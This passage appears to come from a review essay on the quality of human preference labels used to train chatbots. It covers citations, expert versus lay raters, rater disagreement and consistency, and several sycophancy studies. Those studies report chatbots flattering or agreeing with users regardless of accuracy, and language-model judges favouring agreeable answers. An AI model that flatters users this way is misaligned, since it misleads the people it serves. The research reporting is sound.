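The best recent evidence on citations concerns researchers, not lay raters. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons of chatbot answers to scientific questions, judged by 102 researchers who could open the cited sources. They distinguished the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as

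diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites each of four sources twice has a diversity of 2. If it cites one of them five times and the others once each, it still has eight citations, but its diversity is only 1.55.

With length, content and the chatbots involved held constant, an answer's chance of winning was 1.8 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in diversity and 3.5 points lower for each standard deviation increase in citations. The researchers therefore did not favour answers simply for having more citations, though these are correlations and the effects are small.

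In a second dataset of 169 comparisons by 31 PhD-level annotators, the effects were in the same directions but larger (+11.7 points for diversity and −6.5 for number). These annotators also marked down answers whose citations did not match their reference lists. But every comparison was between the same two chatbots, and the analysis did not include a separate rating for each chatbot's overall quality. If one chatbot was better overall and also cited more varied sources, its quality would look like an effect of citation diversity. The same problem may explain why greater length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 points in this dataset but had no significant effect in the larger one.

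Lay raters might behave differently, because they are less likely to open a source or recognise an implausible one. A direct test would show them the same answer with real and invented references. Hou and colleagues ran experiments of this kind only on language-model judges. Shuffling the words in cited titles or changing the publication years made the judges 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to prefer an answer.

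### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Chatbots often agree with users or flatter them whether or not it is deserved, which is called sycophancy. Researchers suspected early on that human raters contributed to it, partly because of *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (Sharma et al., 2023). *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites that paper as evidence that preference data can favour answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful. More recent experiments have varied the flattery directly.

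In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three such experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute based on a real one, where Reddit users had voted that the person in their position was in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the vote, which they did not know about. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed them or did not.

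People who received the affirming replies rated them higher for quality. The 2025 preprint of the same title reports a difference of about 9% for both the imagined and the real conflicts. Each person saw only one kind of reply, so no one chose between the two.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a measure closer to a preference label. In one of its studies, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen 54.6% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Many participants therefore seem to have chosen the chatbot they found most pleasant to talk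 to. That is a reasonable way to answer the question, but it makes their choices a poor guide to which chatbot is right.

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated the quality of replies to personal and workplace conflicts that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings rose from critical replies to neutral or mildly affirming ones, then fell as the flattery became stronger.

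Naveed and Fain's results fit this pattern. They assigned Prolific workers to one of four versions of a chatbot. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and one had no special instructions. In one study, 200 people discussed topics such as the four-day week with the chatbot, and in another, 198 people used it for feedback on emails they had written. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one, but with about 50 people per version, each study could reliably detect only differences of more than half a standard deviation. As with tone, people seem to penalise a style they dislike more than they reward an exaggerated form of one they like.

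Naveed and Fain describe a gap between accuracy and approval. When a simulated user pushed back on factual questions, the accuracy-first version of the chatbot gave correct answers 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. Participants gave the accuracy-first version low ratings, but they never saw those questions. They discussed matters of opinion or worked on their own emails, so their ratings show that they disliked being contradicted or criticised, not that they preferred false answers to true ones.

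### Are raters to blame for flattering chatbots?

Bharadwaj and colleagues used preference labels to test whether raters favour sycophantic answers. They took 100 questions that expressed an opinion, for example on whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and created a neutral and a more agreeable answer to each. Prolific workers preferred the agreeable answer about 50% of the time. Three language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred it 75% to 85% of the time.

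The human result looks more like indifference, or a mixture of opposing tastes, than a shared bias. The reported agreement rate implies that all three raters agreed on only 19 of the 85 pairs with a clear verdict. If they had chosen at random, with no ties allowed, they would have agreed on about 21. The 95% interval, about 39% to 61%, is too wide to rule out a modest bias, but it does rule out one as strong as the judges'.

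Many developers now use language models to label pairs of answers because they are cheaper than people. If a chatbot trained on such labels flatters its users, the cause may be the model that labelled the answers rather than any human rater. Researchers who use a language model in place of lay raters would also overestimate how much people like flattery. Even when people supply the labels, training can exaggerate small preferences in them.

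Raters may still contribute to the problem in some settings. Bharadwaj and colleagues' workers judged replies to opinions attributed to someone else, so the replies did not flatter the workers themselves. The rewriting instructions also asked for agreement that was not excessive. In the experiments that found a clear preference for sycophancy, people discussed their own conflicts and opinions or imagined themselves in the dispute. Training data can come from either situation, because paid raters usually judge replies to other people's messages, while a thumbs-up button or a public voting site records the reaction of the person who wrote the message. If people judge replies differently when they are the ones being flattered, feedback from a chatbot's own users would carry more of this bias than labels from paid strangers. Showing the same pairs of answers to both groups would test that.

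## Do experts label better, and is disagreement always error?

Experts can check things that lay raters cannot, so their labels should be better when one of the two answers is correct. On matters of taste, the two groups may want different things. Experts also disagree a lot with each other, and their answer keys contain mistakes. A gap between lay and expert labels therefore does not by itself show that lay raters are biased.

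### Is a dismissive reply comforting?

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared crowd workers with three experts on 200 written conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. Raters scored, for example, how much the helper validated or dismissed the other person's emotions.

In one set of 50 conversations about problems at work, experts and crowd workers sometimes read the same words in opposite ways. When the experts judged a reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker had read it as validating or understanding in 48% of conversations. No two experts disagreed in this way. One helper wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts found this dismissive because it treats a personal problem as something everyone has. Of four crowd workers, one thought it validated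 the person's emotions, another that it encouraged them to say more, and a third that it showed understanding, while the fourth agreed with the experts.

The 48% figure overstates how often a typical crowd worker misread a dismissive reply, because a conversation usually had three crowd ratings. If each crowd worker had a 20% chance of misreading such a reply, at least one of three would do so 49% of the time. The comparison also favours the experts. Kumar and colleagues took the median of the three expert scores, so a reply counted as dismissive only if at least two experts thought it was, and at most one could disagree. The experts also co-wrote the paper, and one had trained with another.

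These were ratings of single conversations, and they don't translate directly into preference labels. Crowd workers gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of the 21 questions, but someone who adds a point to every reply will still choose the same winner from any pair. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), raters judging aesthetics had average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and they agreed more closely with the group's ranking when they compared pairs than when they scored items one at a time. Some of the gap between Kumar and colleagues' experts and crowd workers would probably disappear in pairwise choices, though a rater who mistakes dismissal for support could still pick the wrong reply.

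It is also unclear whether the experts were right. For six questions, Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the people who had asked for support. The crowd agreed only weakly with these support-seekers, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33, and the experts agreed with them even less, at 0.11. Weighted kappa penalises large differences in score more than small ones. Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd and the support-seekers may both have been generous out of politeness, which would make their scores similar even if they valued different things. Still, a developer who wants a chatbot to make people feel understood has some reason to prefer the crowd's labels, while one who wants it to follow established methods of giving support should prefer the experts'.

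### Experts and crowd workers on the same pairs

MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, each judged by two crowd workers and two experts. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares expert and crowd labels on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, counting ties, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

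That may reflect a difference between experts and lay people, but it could also arise by chance. Suppose the groups have identical preferences, and every rater has an 82% chance of picking the more popular of two answers. When two experts agree with each other and two crowd workers agree with each other, the two groups would still pick opposite answers about 9% of the time. Researchers could find the right baseline by regrouping the four raters into two mixed panels, each with one expert and one crowd worker, and counting how often those panels contradict each other.

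MT-Bench, another set of chatbot comparisons, gives a rough idea of how often two well-qualified groups contradict each other. Jha compared labels from the benchmark's own authors with labels from experts they had recruited. The two groups named opposite winners on 8.5% of the 246 items where each group was unanimous, about as often as the experts and the crowd did in MultiPref.

Switching from expert to crowd labels did not change any chatbot's place in either six-model ranking. In MultiPref, no chatbot's share of wins changed by more than 2.8 percentage points. But large differences in opposite directions on particular kinds of question could cancel out in those averages, and Jha does not break the results down by subject. The results therefore don't show whether raters' degrees matter more for code or medicine than for casual requests.

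One result suggests that the crowd and the experts differ by more than chance. Jha had three language models judge a sample of the pairs, and all three agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The cause is unknown. Jha first attributed the gap to noise in the labels, but noise should have made it larger for the more consistent models, and it was smaller.

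### When trained writers and ordinary readers disagree

Experts and non-experts most clearly show opposite preferences in fiction and literary non-fiction. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked AI models and writers trained in leading US creative writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Readers then saw one human and one AI excerpt, without being told which was which, and chose the better one. The readers were 28 trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people from Prolific.

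Some of the AI excerpts came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received instructions and examples. Others came from versions of ChatGPT that the researchers had further trained on one author's complete works. The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt.

| Question | AI text | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | Instructions only | 27% | 57% |
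| Which is better written? | Trained on the author | 58% | 70% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Instructions only | 29% | 51% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Trained on the author | 74% | 80% |

The percentages for "instructions only" are converted from the paper's odds ratios. An odds ratio of 0.13 corresponds to the trained writers choosing the AI excerpt 27% of the time, a preference for human text of a little under three to one. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the preference as six- to eight-fold, based on odds ratios of 0.16 and 0.13, but their ratio divides the odds that the AI text wins by the odds that the human text wins, which squares the preference. The same conversion reproduces the percentages the paper reports for the specially trained models.

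The two groups tended to judge the quality of the first kind of AI text in opposite ways, though no fact about the excerpts makes either group wrong. A reward model trained on the general readers' labels would favour this kind of text, while one trained on the writers' labels would penalise it.

The trained writers agreed with one another much more than the general readers did, with a kappa for quality of 0.41 compared with 0.08. They may have recognised good writing more reliably, or similar courses may have taught them similar tastes. They were also judging work by people with the same training, but loyalty to a shared style can't be the whole explanation, because they preferred the specially trained AI to their fellow writers.

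The trained writers also tended to reject text that detection software identified as AI-generated, while general readers hardly did. Clichés and other measured features of style explained about 16% of this tendency. The writers may have noticed other flaws that the researchers didn't measure, or disliked anything that sounded like a chatbot.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also found that taste in stories is related to expertise. It used a statistical model to estimate how much weight each reader gave to features of a text, then grouped readers with similar weights. One of the two main groups consisted largely of lay readers, who valued readable prose and a varied vocabulary. Their choices followed a pattern, so it would be a mistake to treat their disagreements with experts as random noise. Removing these disagreements as bias would mean deciding that the experts' taste is correct.

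### How often do experts agree with each other?

If experts often disagree, a lay rater who disagrees with one expert may agree with another. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to judge research proposals written by an AI model. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A researcher who scored one proposal higher than another was counted as preferring the higher-scored one.

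Before any discussion, one researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues then compared the preferences that researchers revised after discussion, pairing researchers who had not talked to each other. These matched 49% of the time, so discussion did not improve agreement overall, but the rate was 68% when the first researcher reported strong confidence.

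The paper's main figure for human performance, 77%, applies to 92 selected pairs. In each pair, a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The figure therefore measures how often experts agree when one of them sees a clear winner. It is also imprecise, because Baig and colleagues could check it on only 85 pairs. If those pairs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 67% to 85%, but many share a proposal, so the interval is wider.

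A label from one of these researchers would therefore be a poor standard for judging a lay rater. A lay rater who agreed with an expert 53% of the time would match the rate at which the experts agreed with each other on the unfiltered proposals, but would fall well short of their rate on the filtered pairs.

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a small language model imitate nine experts who had scored business proposals. Without any examples, the model gave exactly the same score as one expert 34% of the time, but matched another only 2% of the time. They see this as evidence that experts judge in very different ways. But a model that gives many fours will often match an expert who also gives many fours, even if the two rank the proposals differently. The result is therefore weaker evidence of disagreement than a direct comparison of experts'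 scores on the same proposals would be.

Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to write down their criteria. Adding these criteria to the information used to adjust the model made it worse at predicting the scores of seven of the nine experts. The model may have been too weak to apply the criteria. The experts may also have relied on knowledge they could not put into words, or reconstructed their reasons when they filled in the questionnaire after scoring. So asking raters to explain their standards may not reveal how they choose.

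### Expert answer keys contain mistakes

When a question has a correct answer, researchers can use an answer key instead of an expert's preference, but they still rely on an expert to write the key.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists, who also supplied solutions that were supposed to be easy to verify. The best AI agent gave the right final answer to 49. After the final runs, an automated analysis showed that two problems did not fully specify their conventions, so the grading key had to allow for more than one choice. Chandra and colleagues warn that other ambiguities may remain undetected.

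Some other expert-written tests have far more faults. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by subject experts. The audit attributed failures on 86 of them to faults in the test. Removing those questions raised one model's average score from 47% to 79%. Reviewers found faults in 30 of the 50 questions in another expert-written set, on condensed matter physics.

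None of these tests involved preference labels, but researchers could easily build preference pairs from them by matching each official answer with a different one. If the official answer is wrong, a rater who picks the correct answer will count as biased or careless. Frontier physics is an extreme case, and the official answer to a question about a well-known date is much less likely to be wrong. The risk is greatest on hard questions, where researchers also most want expert labels.

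### Does a rater's background make a difference?

Studies often identify experts by a qualification or by their own claim of expertise. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) tested how useful such a claim is. Participants read Reddit comments and decided whether "they" referred to a group, one specific person, or any person of a certain kind, as in "any expert worth their salt". The task measured accuracy against Hartmann's answer key, not preference.

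| Group | Participants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific workers who claimed skills in "English language" | 41 | 68.5% |
| Prolific workers who did not | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students chosen for high performance in linguistics classes | 7 | 80.8% |

Claiming expertise made almost no difference. Hartmann suspects that Prolific workers did not realise the category "English language" meant linguistics. The students did better even though English was not their first language, which suggests that checking people's knowledge works better than asking them about it. But there were only seven students, two had taken a related course, and their advantage over the Prolific workers was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). All participants were women aged 20 to 27, so the results may not hold for other groups.

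Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported a much larger effect. They gave ten people a reasoning test, grouped them by score, and had them judge whether GPT-4 had answered other reasoning questions correctly. High scorers disagreed with the answer key on 8% of the answers and low scorers on 34%.

This is weak evidence about preference labels. The first test measured the ability that the second task required, so it is unsurprising that people who could solve such problems were better at marking them. One psychology student wrote the entire answer key, and with only ten participants, a few unusual people could account for much of the difference. The result makes sense for checkable questions, where a rater who can work out the answer has a clear advantage, but it gives no reason to think that people who reason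 well are better judges of essays.

A qualification can thus be relevant to only part of a choice. A pharmacist comparing two answers about a drug is more likely than a lay rater to notice a dangerous dose. But if both answers are accurate, the pharmacist may prefer technical language that a patient would find hard to follow. In that case, the lay rater's label could be more useful for a chatbot meant for patients.

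### What do raters disagree about?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer separately, so the researchers treated the difference between a rater's scores for two answers as a preference. They then selected pairs on which raters favoured different answers, excluding those where all preferences were slight. These made up about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

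They read 100 of these disagreements from each dataset and listed ten causes, grouped into four classes. The table shows how often each cause appeared. The shares add up to about 160% because one disagreement can have several causes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
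| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits on what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | An answer contains false or broken text | 14% | 24% |

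For example, one person asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer took 356 words to list things to consider, and the other took 53 words to say that it depends on the recipient. In another request, a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. In one answer the chatbot described itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Raters can reasonably disagree about which answer is better in each pair.

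Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater errors. The table supports only the weaker conclusion that most disagreements involve matters on which people could reasonably differ. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters. One rater might choose a long answer because they want detail, and another because they can't check the content and take length as a sign of knowledge. Both choices would appear under "length and amount of detail", although only the first rater made an informed choice.

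The "errors" row refers to mistakes in the chatbot's answers, which some raters may have missed or considered unimportant. The list has no category for raters who clicked carelessly or misread the request, so Zhang and colleagues could not estimate how much of the disagreement was random error. An earlier taxonomy by Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), for judgements of offensive language on Twitter, did include sloppiness, along with subjectivity and missing context.

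A study of disagreements also cannot detect a bias that everyone shares, because pairs that everyone agrees on never enter the sample. The 14% and 24% in the table therefore can't be used to estimate how many labels in the full datasets are wrong.

Baig and colleagues had better evidence about causes, because they recorded their researchers' discussions and used a language model to classify the transcripts. In 17% of disagreements, one of the researchers had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. These 26% are errors by the researchers' own standards. Unclear proposals or prompts accounted for another 11%. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, and in 21%, they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. The remaining 19% had other causes.

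Even among these experts, plain mistakes caused a sizeable minority of disagreements, and differences in values caused a similar share. Different expectations about facts are harder to classify, because one researcher may well be wrong about the technique, but nobody will know which one until someone tries it.

### Telling bias from a difference in taste

A researcher first has to decide whose preference the labels should record. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A majority label describes the group correctly, but the 49% who disagree with it have not made a mistake. If the goal is to predict each person's choice, the majority label is wrong for almost half of them.

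An experiment can test whether raters' choices depend on missing information. Suppose 100 lay raters compare a clearly written answer that contains a wrong drug dose with a duller but accurate one, and 60 choose the clear answer. A second group of 100 learns about the wrong dose before choosing, and only 25 choose the clear answer. About 35 of the original 60 choices therefore depended on not knowing about the mistake. The other 25 reflect a preference that raters would keep after learning about it, even if an expert would consider it unwise.

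Pointing out a mistake also hints to raters which choice the researchers want. To measure how much the warning itself changes choices, researchers could tell a third group about a harmless flaw in the same answer, such as a typo. They could also add experts to the experiment to find out why the groups differ. If informed lay raters choose as the experts do, the original gap was probably due to knowledge, but if a gap remains, different priorities are the more likely cause.

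This method works less well for literature, because there may be no missing fact to supply. Researchers could point out clichés to general readers and see whether they still like the text. But readers who change their minds may have either learned to see a flaw or adopted the taste of the person who pointed it out.

Many disagreements also leave open whether a rater has a lasting preference or chose differently on one occasion by chance. Separating these requires several labels from the same person. Barreto and colleagues' theory shows why that conflicts with another goal, estimating what the whole population prefers. If m raters each label n pairs, their limit on the error from using a sample instead of the whole population shrinks roughly in proportion to

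√[(W/n + B) / m].

W is how much a model's prediction error varies across a typical rater's labels, and B is how much its average error varies between raters. Only adding raters can reduce the effect of B.

Suppose W is 0.20, B is 0.05 and the researchers can afford 1,000 labels. With 10 raters and 100 labels each, the expression equals 0.072. With 1,000 raters and one label each, it equals 0.016. Collecting one label per person is therefore the best way to estimate the average preference, but researchers cannot tell from those labels whether someone who disagreed with the majority would do so consistently. A study of bias needs many raters who each label several pairs, with enough pairs in common to compare the raters.

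Consistent disagreement can have causes other than taste or bias. Hartmann's instructions said that words such as "everyone" and "no one" were plural, but many participants treated them as referring to any person of a certain kind. They seem to have followed the general definition in the instructions, or noticed that these words take a singular verb. Under the answer key, they all made the same mistake. After reading their comments, Hartmann decided that the categories were inconsistent and revised them.

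## Would the same rater give the same label again?

Showing someone the same pair twice is the most direct way to test whether a label reflects a lasting preference. People usually repeat a clear choice but often change a close one. These changes are mostly the kind of random error that algorithms already allow for. There is less evidence of bias, where wording, screen order or tiredness pushes many raters' labels in the same direction.

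### Preferences made on the spot

Psychologists have long doubted that people have a preference ready for every question. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995), as Ghafouri and colleagues summarise it, argues that people often build a preference when someone asks for it, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. How someone asks can therefore change the answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed in 1971 that people may choose A over B in a direct comparison but give B the higher number when they score each one.

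People may also not know what drove their choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position when explaining why. Position could have this much influence because nothing else differed, so it should matter less when one chatbot answer is clearly better than the other.

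Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) had people choose between faces and then secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for choices they had not made. The researchers call this *choice blindness*.

### Defending the rejected answer

Wu adapted this experiment to preference labels. Fifty Prolific workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preference labels made by the AI company Anthropic. For half of the pairs, Wu then showed the worker one answer on a new page, under a heading that identified it as the one they had selected as better, and asked why they had chosen it. On four of these pages, the answer was the one the worker had rejected.

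Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, but was then shown the rejected answer in its place, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

The swap happened after participants had made their choices, so it didn't affect their labels, and the 91% is not a label error rate. Wu argues that people who notice a swap but say nothing produce the same corrupted training signal as people who don't notice. That would be true if a labelling site swapped the answers after the choice and saved the swapped answer, but an ordinary site saves the original click.

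The 91% figure also doesn't measure how many swaps went unnoticed, because Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant's explanation explicitly said that the answer was not the one they had chosen. Criticising the answer did not count. The page showed neither the other answer nor the letters A and B, so participants had to rely on memory, and some may have assumed that they had clicked the wrong button or that the website was right.

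Some participants in the study seem to have noticed the swaps without objecting. The 18 objections came from 11 of the 50 participants, but nine of the other 39 described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end. Some explanations also fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen.

Many participants may have had weak preferences. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Two people who each picked the more popular answer 67% of the time would agree with each other about 56% of the time, so the two answers in many of the pairs were probably close.

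The experiment is more informative about explanations than about labels. People's explanations for answers they had rejected were as long as those for answers they had chosen, and took as long to write. Developers who ask raters to justify their labels therefore can't treat a fluent justification as proof that the rater chose carefully. Wu would have had to show participants the same pairs again to learn whether they would make the same choices.

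### What happens when people choose again?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether raters repeat their labels. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them, and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

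| First choice | Same answer preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The other 32% may include moves from a preference to a tie as well as reversals, since the scale allowed "about the same" and such a move seems to count as a change. The sample is also small. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate would be 57% to 77%, and the difference between slight and strong preferences would not be statistically significant.

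Raters changed one label in three, which is what we would expect if each label had a 20% chance of being wrong by the rater's own standard. Ignoring ties, someone who picks their favourite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, will pick the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The Bradley-Terry model predicts a 20% error rate at a score gap of about 1.4. Repeating the question revealed a lot of error but no sign that it was systematic.

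Larger studies have asked people to make the same moral choice more than once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked Prolific workers which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 pairs. In the second of their two studies, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled. The table shows how all responses split between the two patients and how often, on average, a person gave their own more common answer.

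| Pair | Split between patients | Person's own usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Three uncontroversial pairs | 99% to 1% or more uneven | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Controversial pair 1 | 63% to 37% | 85.8% |
| Controversial pair 2 | 53% to 47% | 86.4% |
| Controversial pair 3 | 72% to 28% | 87.9% |

Raters split about evenly on the second controversial pair, but they gave their own more common answer 86% of the time. If each had tossed a coin 10 to 20 times instead, that figure would have been only about 60%. Most of the disagreement therefore came from lasting differences between people.

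*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who departs from their usual choice 20% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 32% of the time, so the least stable kidney choices were about as changeable as the choices between chatbot answers. These figures may overstate the typical rater's consistency, because two thirds of the people who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions and are not in the analysis.

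Some of the change was systematic. Some participants relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics in later sessions. A person might, for example, start by weighing eight characteristics and end by looking only at life expectancy. Also, the further apart two sessions were, the less the models fitted to their choices agreed. Keswani and colleagues point out that developers should perhaps follow such a change if it comes from reflection and ignore it if it comes from fatigue. The choices alone don't show whether reflection or fatigue caused the change.

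### Do raters score the same content differently?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers. In PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Prolific workers each rated how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues searched for similar items that the same person had rated and called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

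One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. But the paper's appendix shows that the totals also include many reasonable differences.

In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent cases compared identical answers. In almost all of the others, the question was the same but the answers differed, and a rater may have had good reason to prefer one. PRISM does not report how many of the 547 consistent cases involved identical answers, so we can't calculate how often people gave the same answer a different score.

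The paper also reports that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent in 56.4% of cases, which seems hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9%. The median probably comes from a much larger pool, though both figures could describe the same cases if a few very consistent raters supplied most of them. An appendix table lists 43,933 PRISM pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. The rate there barely changes with the similarity of the questions, from 54.0% for loosely similar questions to 54.8% for identical ones. If the differences came from unstable raters, we would expect fewer of them on identical questions. The pool therefore probably consists largely of different answers to similar questions, so its median is weak evidence about whether people contradict themselves.

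The 673 PluriHarms cases come from just seven pairs of requests, with up to 100 people rating each pair. The researchers themselves judged that four of these pairs differ in how harmful they are. In 106 cases, the rater scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected, but these cases still count towards the 240 inconsistencies.

The other three pairs each contain the same request in different words, which makes them a better test. The two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of 281 cases, and by more than 30 in 17%. The wording clearly affected some scores, but for two of the three pairs the differences went both ways and the averages were almost equal. Only the third pair's scores differed mostly in one direction. Its two requests, both for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, averaged 80 and 65 points. One mentions ignoring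 alarms and the other suppressing automatic shutdowns, so some raters may have seen a real difference.

### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent raters scored content 13 points less harmful on average, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm score. If inconsistent raters lean one way, their errors won't cancel out. But this analysis measures inconsistency differently. It compares how much a person's scores vary among requests on one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary among random sets of the same person's scores:

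inconsistency = variance within the theme / expected variance in a random set of the same size

Li, Mire and colleagues deliberately wrote requests on each theme that range from benign to dangerous. A rater who separates mild privacy requests from serious ones will therefore look less consistent than one who scores them all at 80.

Another problem is that raters who score near the top of the scale have less room to vary. For example, a strict and a lenient rater might see the same differences in severity between ten requests, and give scores that would be exactly 30 points apart if the scale didn't stop at 0 and 100.

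| Rater | Five requests on one theme | Five other requests | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60, 75, 90, 100, 100 | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 0.37 |
| Lenient | 30, 45, 60, 75, 90 | 0, 0, 10, 20, 30 | 0.58 |

Neither rater contradicts themselves, but the lenient one looks less consistent. Dividing by each person's overall variance was meant to correct for differences in how people use the scale, but it doesn't do so here. The limits of the scale could therefore produce at least part of the correlation of −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues do not test how much of the correlation remains after accounting for those limits.

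Filtering out inconsistent raters reversed 11% of majority verdicts, not 18.6% as published. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each request scored above 50. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure seems to come from adding the 17 and the 11, although only the 17 resulted from filtering out inconsistent raters.

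Even the 11% figure may not apply to ordinary data, because Li, Mire and colleagues chose requests to provoke disagreement, with 64% of them in the middle of the intended range of harm. On such requests, a small change in average strictness can reverse the verdict. Using a random half of the raters would probably have reversed some verdicts too, but the paper does not report that comparison.

More educated raters were no more consistent than others, and age, income, politics and the other recorded traits didn't predict inconsistency well either. This suggests that developers can't find consistent raters by looking at their backgrounds, although general education is not the same as expertise in a subject.

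These findings concern scores for single items. Preference labels may be more stable, because a rater in a harsher mood can score both answers lower and still prefer the same one. They also avoid the differences in scale use found in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. But Lichtenstein and Slovic's reversals show that a person can choose one option and still score the other higher.

### Does the order of the answers change the label?

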